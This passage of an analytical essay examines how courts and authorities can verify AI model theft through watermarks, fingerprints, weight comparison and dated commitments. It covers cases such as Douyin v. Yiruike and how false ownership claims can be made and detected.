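Rejecting $H_0$ means only that the suspect model recognises more of the images than the chosen rate allows. To conclude that the model is a copy, the court must also accept that the rate was right for this model and that nobody else trained on the images. To find theft, it must also find that the defendant had no right to use the weights.

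A customer with a valid licence may run a model that passes every test, and so may a company that bought its model from a contractor without knowing where the contractor got it. The court has to use contracts and correspondence to determine whether the user had a licence and what it knew about the model's origin. A separate watermark in each customer's copy can help by showing which copy the suspect model came from.

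Two models may also resemble each other because both started from the same public model. Suppose the public base has weights $\theta_b$, the owner's model is $\theta_b+d_o$ and the suspect is $\theta_b+d_s$. Comparing the full weights will show a close match even if the two companies never had any contact. A verifier who has the base can subtract it and compare only the changes:

$$\cos(d_o,d_s)=\frac{d_o\cdot d_s}{\lVert d_o\rVert\,\lVert d_s\rVert}.$$

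If the suspect started from the owner's model, then $d_s=d_o+u$, where $u$ is the change from the suspect's own training. When $u$ is as long as $d_o$ and unrelated to it, the cosine between $d_s$ and $d_o$ is about 0.71. If the companies fine-tuned the base separately, the cosine should be near zero, although training on similar data would raise it. The verifier therefore needs to know what separately trained models usually score. Long retraining also weakens the evidence. If $u$ is ten times as long as $d_o$, the cosine falls to about 0.10.

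A watermark avoids much of this difficulty because the owner adds it after downloading the base, so other models from the same base don't have it.

A negative result proves less than a positive one. The protocol by Jiang and colleagues has two possible verdicts, "Verified" and "Rejected", but a rejected claim may still be true. The defendant may have removed the evidence. If the licence also forbade distillation, the defendant may have broken the licence by distilling the model, without copying any weights. "Inconclusive" would often be more accurate than "Rejected".

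### Why a small p-value is not the probability of guilt

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the suspect is unrelated. A court wants to know the reverse, how likely the suspect is to be a copy given the result. That also depends on how likely it was before the test:

$$\frac{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{unrelated}\mid\text{positive})}
=\frac{P(\text{copy})}{P(\text{unrelated})}\times\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} .$$

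The table shows the result for a test that detects 90% of copies.

| Chance of a copy before the test | After a positive result, one false alarm in a million | After a positive result, one false alarm in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.999% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47% | 0.009% |

The first row might describe a company that hired the owner's engineers shortly before launching a similar product. The last might describe a model that the owner found by scanning a million uploads, with no other reason for suspicion. Even if the test gives only one false alarm in a million, an accusation in the last case is about as likely to be wrong as right.

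The right-hand column matters even when the reported false-positive rate is one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an error, such as a badly calibrated threshold or a mix-up of files, makes this innocent model test positive. The real false-positive rate is then about 1%, however small the p-value. Testing more unrelated models could reveal such an error, whereas testing more pictures would only make the p-value smaller.

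Qi and colleagues compared the marked model with twelve unmarked reference models, and the difference in watermark score was always between 0.856 and 0.899. An expert could therefore tell a court that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of reference. Measuring the false-positive rate would require separate tests on unmarked suspect models.

An expert can explain how much more likely the test result is if the model is a copy than if it is unrelated. The probability that it was copied, before considering the test, depends on facts such as access, dates and former employees, which are for the court to assess.

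### Keeping the owner's secret

Qi and colleagues write that the authority can reach a verdict without disclosing the owner's private information. The authority may not have to reveal the secret to the defendant, but it must have the private classifier to run the test. The defendant also has a good reason to ask for a copy, because its expert may want to try the classifier on other innocent generators.

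Courts already handle a similar conflict when companies sue over software. A US court can issue a protective order that lets only outside lawyers and independent experts see the secret, often on a computer without an internet connection. The order can also protect the defendant's weights, since an innocent defendant would not want a competitor to study them. However, the order relies on the threat of penalties, and it can't make an expert forget what they saw. There is no direct evidence on how well such orders protect watermark secrets.

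A leaked secret is most harmful in future cases, because it doesn't affect copies that investigators have already preserved. An owner with several suspects should therefore try to secure copies of all the suspects' models before revealing the secret in the first case.

Owners can also prepare more than one secret. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, an owner could divide the 5,000 private images into ten groups and disclose one group per case. At the hit rate they measured, a stolen model would recognise about 377 of 500 images, while an unrelated one should recognise at most one. However, a defendant who sees 500 images learns what kind the owner uses and could make the model worse at restoring all similar images.

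Qi and colleagues tried three pairs of categories for their watermark: dogs and cats, black and white, and ships and trucks. Each worked every time. But if all three relied on the same private classifier, disclosing it once would expose all three watermarks. An owner would need a separate classifier for each case, and would have to check that the watermarks don't interfere with each other in one model.

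A zero-knowledge proof, like the one PVMark uses for watermarked text, could avoid disclosure altogether. This would be much harder for Cert-LAS because its test generates 10,000 pictures with a large network, and proving a computation in zero knowledge usually takes far longer than running it. The test for a weight watermark such as NeuralMark is a better candidate because it needs little more than a hash and a matrix multiplication.

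Even with the proof, the defendant still could not try the secret on other models. The owner could partly fix this by supplying proofs for unrelated models that the defendant chose. Direct comparison of weights avoids the problem because it needs no secret beyond the two models.

### Douyin v. Yiruike

In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added an effect that turned people in photos and videos into comic characters. Fifty days later, Yiruike launched a similar effect in its camera app, B612. The company behind Douyin sued, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of its model. It asked for 5 million yuan in damages and more than 240,000 yuan in costs, according to Zhong Lun.

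Douyin hired artists to draw comic versions of more than 50,000 photographs. It then adapted CycleGAN, a published network that converts one kind of picture into another, and trained it on the pairs of photographs and drawings. Douyin's developers repeatedly changed the network and its parameters, and artists corrected flaws that the model couldn't fix.

*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes compiled by an office of the Beijing Communist Party committee (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), gives the fullest account of the technical comparison. Experts first compared the pictures and found the same overall style, small details and faults. They then compared the models and found that the structure, resolution and activation functions (the simple formulas applied between layers) were highly similar, as were the data in the convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters.

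Some of these similarities are stronger evidence than others. Many developers choose the same resolution or activation function, and two companies that start from CycleGAN will share much of its structure. But the experts found that Douyin's structure differed clearly from other networks of this type. Zhong Lun adds that other companies' comic effects gave noticeably different results on the same photographs. The shared faults are better evidence than the shared style, because developers don't try to reproduce faults. The convolutional data are probably the best evidence, because training from different random values should produce different filters even with the same design.

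None of the published accounts shows how closely the numbers matched or how often unrelated models would match that closely. The experts found some differences but thought they had little effect on the output. They considered it unlikely that the two companies had designed such similar models independently.

Yiruike replied that an outside developer had created its model independently. The court said Yiruike had to prove this, but the company never produced adequate records of the design, training data or adjustments. An honest developer would normally have such records, so their absence is some evidence of copying, though a small company that bought a model from a contractor might struggle to get them. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court found it "highly probable" that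 Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly, given the opportunity for access, the similarity of the models and the lack of proof of independent work.

The first court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025. In September, China's Supreme People's Court included the case among the typical cases it publishes to help courts apply the law consistently.

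### Why Douyin won under unfair-competition law

Both courts relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule for conduct that no specific rule covers. The appeal court held that Douyin's investment had given it a competitive interest in the structure and parameters of its model. It also recognised an industry standard of business ethics that companies must get permission before using a model someone else has improved through training. The court found that Yiruike had broken that standard, saved itself the cost of the drawings and training, and competed for the same users.

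Douyin had also claimed copyright in the comic pictures, and the first court rejected that claim. It regarded the artists' drawings as a way of collecting data, and the training as building a tool. It also found that the finished picture followed so closely from the user's face that it left no room for personal expression. Zhong Lun explains that neither company appealed the copyright ruling, so the higher court never considered it, and that Douyin had claimed copyright in the pictures, not the model. The appeal court therefore didn't decide whether copyright law protects AI models, although the headline of National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) says the law does not protect them.

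Zhong Lun thinks a model's structure might qualify for protection as software, because people design it and write it in code. The case for the parameters is weaker. A programmer who writes a simple program to compute $y=ax+b$ chooses $a$ and $b$, whereas people who train a model choose the form of the equation and training finds the numbers.

A trade-secret claim over the stolen weights was difficult for Douyin because, as Zhong Lun points out, it had no evidence of how Yiruike had obtained the model. The most plausible explanation was that someone had extracted it from the app, and Chinese law allows reverse engineering as a defence to such a claim. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), an article on trade-secret protection for AI, describes a case with more evidence of access. The defendant's research team included people who had also worked on the plaintiff's, and a Shenzhen court protected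 a recommendation algorithm as a technical secret.

Douyin therefore won without proving that anyone had broken into its systems or leaked its files. Because the legal rule concerned unauthorised use, it was enough to have evidence that one model derived from another, along with access and the missing development records. The same expert findings might not have been enough under a law that required proof of improper acquisition.

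Yiruike also argued that Douyin had trained on unlawfully obtained photographs. The appeal court rejected this argument because Yiruike had not shown that the photographs were directly connected to the choice of structure and parameters. That reasoning is technically hard to accept, since training on the photographs and drawings produced the parameters. The ruling leaves open whether a court would protect a model if the defendant had better evidence that the training data were unlawful.

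The Beijing casebook warns against applying the general rule too broadly and says courts should accept similarity that comes from public research or lawful improvements. To follow that advice, a court needs to know how similar independently developed models usually are.

### Pangu and Qwen: a dispute without an authority

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had based its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model. Critics replied that the same calculation gave high scores for models that nobody believed to be related.

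Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could compare them. But there was no evidence of how Huawei had trained its model, and no authority could order it to produce the records. The group's method resembles PDF, which performed very well on LeaFBench, but a correlation of 0.927 means little until someone measures the correlation between unrelated models of similar design. A court could have appointed an expert to do that and required both sides to respond to the result.

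Even a confirmed match would not have shown theft. Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify the model and use it commercially if they keep the required notices. A match would instead have raised the question of whether Huawei had followed those terms and described its model's origin honestly.

### What a court would ask about a watermark test

As of late 2026, no published judgment appears to rely on a planted watermark or on a fingerprint test with a stated error rate. The experts in the Douyin case compared the models directly, and the accounts of the case mention neither a watermark nor such a test.

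In US federal courts, Rule 702 would require the owner to show that its expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it, and how widely experts in the field accept it.

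Current methods would do well on some of these points. Researchers have tested them extensively, and conferences accepted the papers by Qi and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues in 2026. The error rate is the main weakness, because both papers tested few unrelated models. There is also no agreed standard for choosing a threshold. The defence would certainly cite the attacks by Nasery and colleagues on language-model schemes, although a successful attack usually makes a test miss real copies and doesn't show that the test accuses innocent developers.

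An expert's written report could answer many objections. It should give the hashes of both models, the hypothesis, the threshold and the date the owner fixed it. It should also list every unrelated model the expert tested, including any that came close to a positive result, and give the number of other suspects the owner checked before choosing this one.

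## What stops a false claim of ownership?

An honest owner's test can flag an innocent model by accident, but a dishonest accuser can also try to make that happen, and most research leaves this accuser out. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which marks language models with secret prompts, the only adversary is a thief who alters the stolen model or filters the queries. *SIF* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, likewise assumes an honest developer and a dishonest "stealer". Hu and colleagues include a malicious claimant in their threat model, but they tested only attacks that try to remove the watermark.

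A false accuser might want damages, the removal of a competitor's product from the market, or the competitor's weights. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *iSeal* that if anyone who claims to own a model can demand to inspect its weights, a false claim becomes a way to steal them.

A false claim of ownership can take two forms. A thief can add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to own it, so both the thief and the real owner can show a valid watermark. Reliable dates resolve most of these cases. An accuser can also claim a model that its developer trained independently, and reliable dates don't prevent that.

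### How an early seal decides between two watermarks

A commitment is a cryptographic seal on a record. It fixes what the record contains without revealing it. Suppose an owner marks an image generator with SleeperMark. On 3 March, before anyone outside the company has the model, the owner writes down its name, a hash of the weights, the trigger, the 48-bit message, the decoder and the threshold of 41 matching bits. It adds a long random number $r$ and computes

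$$c = H(\text{name},\ H(\text{weights}),\ \text{watermark secrets},\ \text{threshold},\ r).$$

The owner publishes only $c$, through a service that certifies the date. Nobody can recover the record from $c$, and the random number stops a rival from guessing a likely record and checking it against $c$. The owner also can't find a different record that gives the same $c$.

The owner releases the model on 10 June. A rival copies it, adds its own watermark and seals a record on 20 July. In the dispute, the authority tests the rival's model and reads 46 of the owner's 48 bits and all 48 of the rival's. Each party then opens its seal by handing over its record and random number. The authority hashes both records and finds that both match the published commitments, but the owner's dates from March, four and a half months before the rival's. The rival could not have sealed its claim that early, because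 it needed the owner's model to make its own version.

The authority can also check both sealed models for both watermarks. The rival's model contains both and the owner's contains only one, as expected if the rival started from the owner's model. A rival might instead search the released model for a pattern that passes as a watermark, but NeuralMark's hash makes this search impractical. Such a pattern could appear in both models, but the rival's seal would still be later than the owner's.

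### What the date leaves open

The seals show who sealed a model first, but that person may not have trained it first. If an employee leaks a model before the owner has sealed it, the thief can seal it and then accuse the real owner. An owner should therefore seal a model as soon as training ends, and perhaps seal a few intermediate versions.

A developer who never made a dated seal of its model has less protection. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no existing model with one. In their protocol, the judge compares dates only if the suspect has a dated seal too. A public release date would often work instead, but a company that kept its model private doesn't have one.

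An accuser can also commit to many claims in advance and reveal only the one that happens to match. If each claim has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an unrelated model, a million independent claims give a 63% chance of at least one match. Standard techniques let the accuser commit to all of them with a single published hash. A registry could prevent this by accepting only one claim per model and charging for it. A much stricter threshold for a match would also help.

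Two parties can both have a true claim to the same model. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a company that publishes a model, a second party that fine-tunes it and a third that fine-tunes the result. The first two can both find their watermarks in the third party's model. The paper proposes checking the earliest public version for the marks to establish the order of descent. This check is less useful when a thief publishes a private model before its owner does, because the earliest public version then also carries the thief's mark.

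### Evidence that matches innocent models

Even a genuine early date doesn't show that the evidence is specific to the accuser's model. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers. They first defined a general form that covers most ownership tests. A claim consists of a set of inputs, the answers the accuser's model should give, any auxiliary information, and a dated commitment to all of this and to the model. The judge checks that both the accuser's model and the suspect model give the recorded answers, that the record matches the commitment, and that the commitment is older than any the suspect has.

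A survey of 16 published schemes (11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints) found that all of them fit this form. The form does not cover watermarks that the verifier reads directly from the weights, such as the one by Uchida and colleagues.

The attack relies on a long-known weakness of classifiers. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that a person would still recognise it, but a classifier mislabels it. The same picture often fools other, separately trained classifiers. A dishonest accuser can register such pictures as "secret" evidence without access to the model they will later accuse. That model may not exist yet, so the date on the claim is genuine. The accuser does need data similar to the victim's, and Liu and colleagues left open whether the attack works against models trained on rare or private data.

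They tested six schemes with 100 pictures each. For most of these schemes, the score of a classifier $F$ is the share of pictures that get the registered wrong label:

$$\text{score}(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ y_i\ne\text{true label of }x_i\big].$$

In the hardest setting, the accuser's model and the innocent one had different designs and shared no training pictures. The table gives the results for small photographs in ten categories. For dataset inference, the numbers are a rescaled measure of how differently the model responds to two sets of pictures.

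| Scheme | Evidence it is meant to use | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Odd pictures with random labels | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | Triggers tied to features the classifier needs | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | Triggers that look like ordinary pictures | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
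| DAWN | Wrong answers given to a few customer queries | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable examples | Pictures that fool only the model and its copies | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | Signs of the owner's training data | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

Some scores repeat because the same altered pictures are used for several schemes. The scores of 69.3 are for schemes that require a particular wrong label, which is harder to produce in a model the accuser has never seen.

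Liu and colleagues also made false claims against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its design or training data. Their own model was trained on a public set of celebrity faces. The first five schemes gave Amazon's model scores of about 68, and dataset inference gave it 99.9, all high enough for a verdict of theft. Dataset inference had given 0 without the manipulation, so overlapping training data doesn't explain the result. But the task had only two labels, so any mistake by Amazon's model was the wrong answer the attack required. The ten-category results are better evidence that the attack works when more than one wrong answer is possible.

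Preparing the evidence took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train models to practise on. Under the mixed threshold, an accuser whose own model had only 75.0% accuracy could still falsely claim ownership of a classifier with 86.3% accuracy.

### Whom each threshold favours

The judge can set the threshold in three ways. The independent threshold is the highest score among several unrelated models that the judge trains. It is usually low, which favours the accuser. The extracted threshold is the lowest score among several copies that the judge makes of a protected model. It is usually high and favours the suspect, because a thief who weakens the evidence slightly more than the judge's copies did will escape. The mixed threshold is the average of the two groups' scores, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible choice in practice. The judge must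 fix the threshold before any claim arrives and use the same one for every claimant.

All six false claims in the table pass the mixed threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted false claims under the extracted threshold, but DAWN also did in this setting, with a score of 69.3 against a threshold of 76.0. The blind watermark resisted because its threshold was 100, the maximum score, which a real thief could escape by spoiling one picture.

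Moving the threshold can't solve the problem. With the scheme by Adi and colleagues, some real copies scored as low as 48, while the innocent model scored 94.3. Any threshold high enough to clear the innocent model would also clear those copies. In dataset inference, the threshold for independent models is higher than the one for extracted models, and unrelated models trained on similar data already score above real copies even when everyone is honest.

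Thresholds for image generators also limit accidental matches but assume that the owner prepared the evidence as instructed. The threshold Qi and colleagues use is closest to the independent method, and SleeperMark's is calculated from a formula.

### What a judge can check

The simplest defence is for the judge to test the accuser's evidence on several models that are certainly unrelated to the accuser's. If they all look stolen, the evidence is worthless. Liu and colleagues think this works, although an accuser who brings many claims could learn about the judge's models and prepare evidence that doesn't make them look stolen. They suggest limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive.

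Testing the evidence on unrelated models exposes a false claim only if a dated seal shows that the accuser committed to the evidence before the suspect model existed. An accuser who has to commit that early can only prepare evidence that matches models in general, so it will also match the judge's unrelated models. Without the seal, the accuser can wait for the suspect model, query it and prepare evidence that matches that model alone. The evidence would then fail to match the unrelated models, which would make the false claim more convincing.

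The judge could also choose the test inputs. With a fingerprint, the judge can wait until a dispute begins to do this, so the owner needs to seal only its name and its model. With a watermark, the judge has to choose the triggers before the owner trains the model to respond to them, even though most models will never be in a dispute.

Another proposal is for the accuser to supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the prescribed steps. For watermarks, such a proof doesn't cover the initial choice of pictures, where the cheating happens. For fingerprints, it would have to cover the model's entire training, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

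Developers could also train their models to resist altered pictures. On the ten-category task, this cut the innocent model's score from 94.3 to 32.5, which is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0 for the scheme by Adi and colleagues. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times slower.

### Evidence derived from a secret key

If a hash function determines part of the evidence, the owner can't simply choose that part. Chain & Hash, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, does this for language models. The owner writes a set $Q$ of ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 possible replies. The reply to question $q_i$ is number

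$$j = H(q_i,\ Q,\ R)\bmod 256$$

on the list. The owner then trains the model to give these replies. Changing one question changes the hash for every question, so nobody can adjust a single pair to suit a particular model.

A dishonest owner can still choose the questions, the replies on the list and their order, and can try as many versions as it likes before sealing one. A claim succeeds with only two correct replies out of ten, whereas Russinovich and colleagues calculate the chance of guessing all ten, which is a negligible $(1/256)^{10}$. They assume that an unrelated model gives any one of the chosen replies once in a thousand times. At that rate, an honest claim would match an unrelated model about once in 22,000 times, and a computer can easily make that many attempts. The list also includes everyday replies such as "Sure" and "Absolutely", which many models would give to a suitable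 question without being trained to.

Requiring five correct replies would cut the chance of an accidental match to about 3 in 10 trillion, under the same assumption. But when Russinovich and colleagues had another model paraphrase the stolen model's answers, only two of the ten replies survived. The low threshold helps to catch thieves who do this, whom a stricter one would miss. It would be better for an authority to supply the list of replies and add its own random number to the hash after the owner has submitted the questions, so that the owner could not try out different versions in private. Russinovich and colleagues argue from the properties of the hash that forgery is infeasible, but they report no experiment with a dishonest accuser.

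In the information-theoretic method of Hu and colleagues, the verifier reads a classifier's answers using a procedure with no trainable parts. Some earlier methods use a trained network for this, which a dishonest owner could train to confirm a false claim. Hu and colleagues instead hash the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key to divide the possible classes into two groups. For each trigger picture, the verifier averages the probabilities in each group and records a 0 or a 1 depending on which average is higher.

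The owner still chooses the key, the trigger pictures and the 0 or 1 that each picture should produce. The hash doesn't cover the pictures, so an accuser could choose a key first and then look for pictures that give the right answers on many models. The experiments, which used 20 unmarked models in each setting and a 5% false-positive rate, show how the test behaves with honestly chosen pictures.

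### Evidence aimed at a fixed target

Many fingerprints only test whether two models respond similarly to the same inputs, and unrelated models respond similarly to very easy pictures. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used such pictures to attack three fingerprints for classifiers. With the ModelDiff fingerprint, the average distance between a dog-breed classifier and unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for real copies. Whether the Zest claim would succeed depends on the threshold, so this is weaker evidence than the results of Liu and colleagues.

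FIT-Print requires a model's responses to the owner's test pictures to produce a registered pattern, such as a 256-bit version of a logo. The owner adjusts the pictures until its own model and some altered copies produce the pattern. At most 80 of the 256 bits may be wrong, and a random result would meet that limit less than once in a billion times. The test recognised all 48 copies. It flagged none of the 144 comparisons with unrelated models, while IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint, flagged 30.6% of them.

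The one-in-a-billion figure applies only to random pictures, but a dishonest owner can choose both the pattern and the test pictures. Shao and colleagues therefore tested an accuser who adjusted the pictures to make unrelated models produce the pattern too. The error rates on other unrelated models hardly changed, and every false claim failed. This is one of the few direct tests of a dishonest accuser, and the result is encouraging. However, the 144 comparisons involve only 48 different models, the accuser used only one kind of optimisation, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a formal proof.

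The margin is also narrower when a service returns only its top label. Unrelated models then got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average with one version of the method, not far above the 31.6% limit. A dishonest accuser would not need to lower the error rate as much, and the experiment with adjusted pictures did not test this case.

### Challenges chosen by the verifier

A verifier can set a task on the day of the test so that the claimant doesn't choose the evidence. In *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025), the verifier picks a photograph, a wrong class and a probability, such as 20% for "teapot". The claimant uses its own copy of the weights to alter the photograph slightly, so that its model gives "teapot" a probability of 20% but still favours the right class. The verifier then sends the altered photograph to the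 suspect service. If the service also returns about 20% for "teapot", the two models match.

The difference between the requested and returned probabilities was close to zero for identical models and nearly as large as the requested probability for different models, even when these were two versions of the same network with different weights. The claimant chooses only the alteration, so it can't prepare evidence years ahead that matches models in general.

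A correct answer to the challenge shows that the claimant has the weights, but a thief has them too, and anyone can download them if the suspect model is public. The challenge therefore can't distinguish an owner from a thief, and it protects an independent developer from a false claim only if that developer's weights are private. The verifier could fix this by accepting answers only from a model that the claimant sealed before the suspect model appeared. Sano and colleagues also tested only exact copies, and fine-tuning may change the precise probabilities.

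In Xiong and colleagues' scheme, a registration authority, rather than the owner, draws a random 128-bit key and assigns a set of texts before the model's release. The key determines an encoder that scrambles text. The owner trains its language model to recover each assigned text from its scrambled form. In a dispute, a judge scrambles one of the texts, sends the scrambled version to the suspect service and checks whether the answer resembles the original.

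This leaves a dishonest owner little to choose except the model, provided the authority controls the encoder. Xiong and colleagues keep the encoder fixed during training because a trained encoder might let even an unmarked model recover the text. But their protocol also has the owner supply the encoder before verification, so the authority should recreate it from the key instead of trusting the owner's copy. Xiong and colleagues calculate that two owners have practically no chance of drawing the same key, but this rules out only an accidental clash.

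### Records of training

An owner can keep a record of how it trained the model, which a thief wouldn't have. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, define the record as the method that set the starting weights, the training algorithms, the data and a series of saved models. Each saved model should follow from the one before:

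$$M_{i+1}=M_i+T_i(M_i,D_i)+z_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the update that the training algorithm calculates from the data $D_i$, and $z_i$ is a small error from the hardware.

Early schemes had the verifier repeat parts of the training, and later ones looked for statistical signs of real training. Researchers found ways to forge training records that passed both kinds of check. Chang and colleagues instead have the verifier construct artificial data that, when used for training, would move one saved model to the next. If the record is genuine, this data should resemble the real task well enough to train new, accurate models. The verifier trains several models on it, tests them on real examples, and accepts the record whose models have the highest average accuracy. This method identified the real trainer in every type of attack simulated.

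A dishonest claimant can still invent the whole record, including the data, the algorithms and every saved model except the last. The test selects the most convincing record, so if the real trainer has lost its records, there may be no competing record to expose the forgery. The threat model also covers only thieves who claim a stolen model as their own. A false accuser could submit an honest record of training its own model, but that record wouldn't show whether the suspect model was derived from the accuser's.

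Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme. Its training record ends in one exact set of weights, so the record no longer matches the stolen model once the thief changes those weights slightly. Training records are probably more useful to an independent developer answering a false claim, as Yiruike's lack of them in the Douyin case suggests. Dated seals on the saved models would make these records much harder to invent afterwards.

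### False claims against generative models

Very few researchers have tested false claims on generative models. There appears to be no published experiment in which an accuser prepares evidence in advance against an independent image generator. Shao and colleagues tried their fingerprint on two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but tested only whether they could read it. They do not know whether it would work on diffusion models, whose outputs vary at random. Xiong and colleagues found that verification failed when they changed part of the key, but this experiment did not test evidence prepared in advance.

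Untested generators aren't necessarily safe from false claims, because their owners often choose more than a set of pictures. A SleeperMark owner also supplies the decoder, and a dishonest one could commit in advance to a decoder that finds its message in any picture. Running the decoder on pictures from a few unmarked generators would quickly expose this.

A subtler accuser could exploit real differences between generators, such as the naturally higher score of unmarked Stable Diffusion XL in tests by Qi and colleagues. If allowed to pick the classifier and the pair of animals, the accuser could look for a combination that separates newer generators from older ones. The authority should therefore choose the reference models itself and include some as recent as the suspect model. In the private-image test by Jiang and colleagues, an accuser could similarly pick images that worsen the known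 calibration errors.

A false claim is hardest to make when the authority compares the models' weights directly. An accuser that sealed its model before the suspect's existed can't have made billions of weights resemble those of a model that someone else hadn't trained yet. The authority must still rule out a shared public base and a leak before the accuser sealed its model. To remove the incentive that Xiong and colleagues describe, the authority should compare the weights itself and never give the accuser the suspect's weights.
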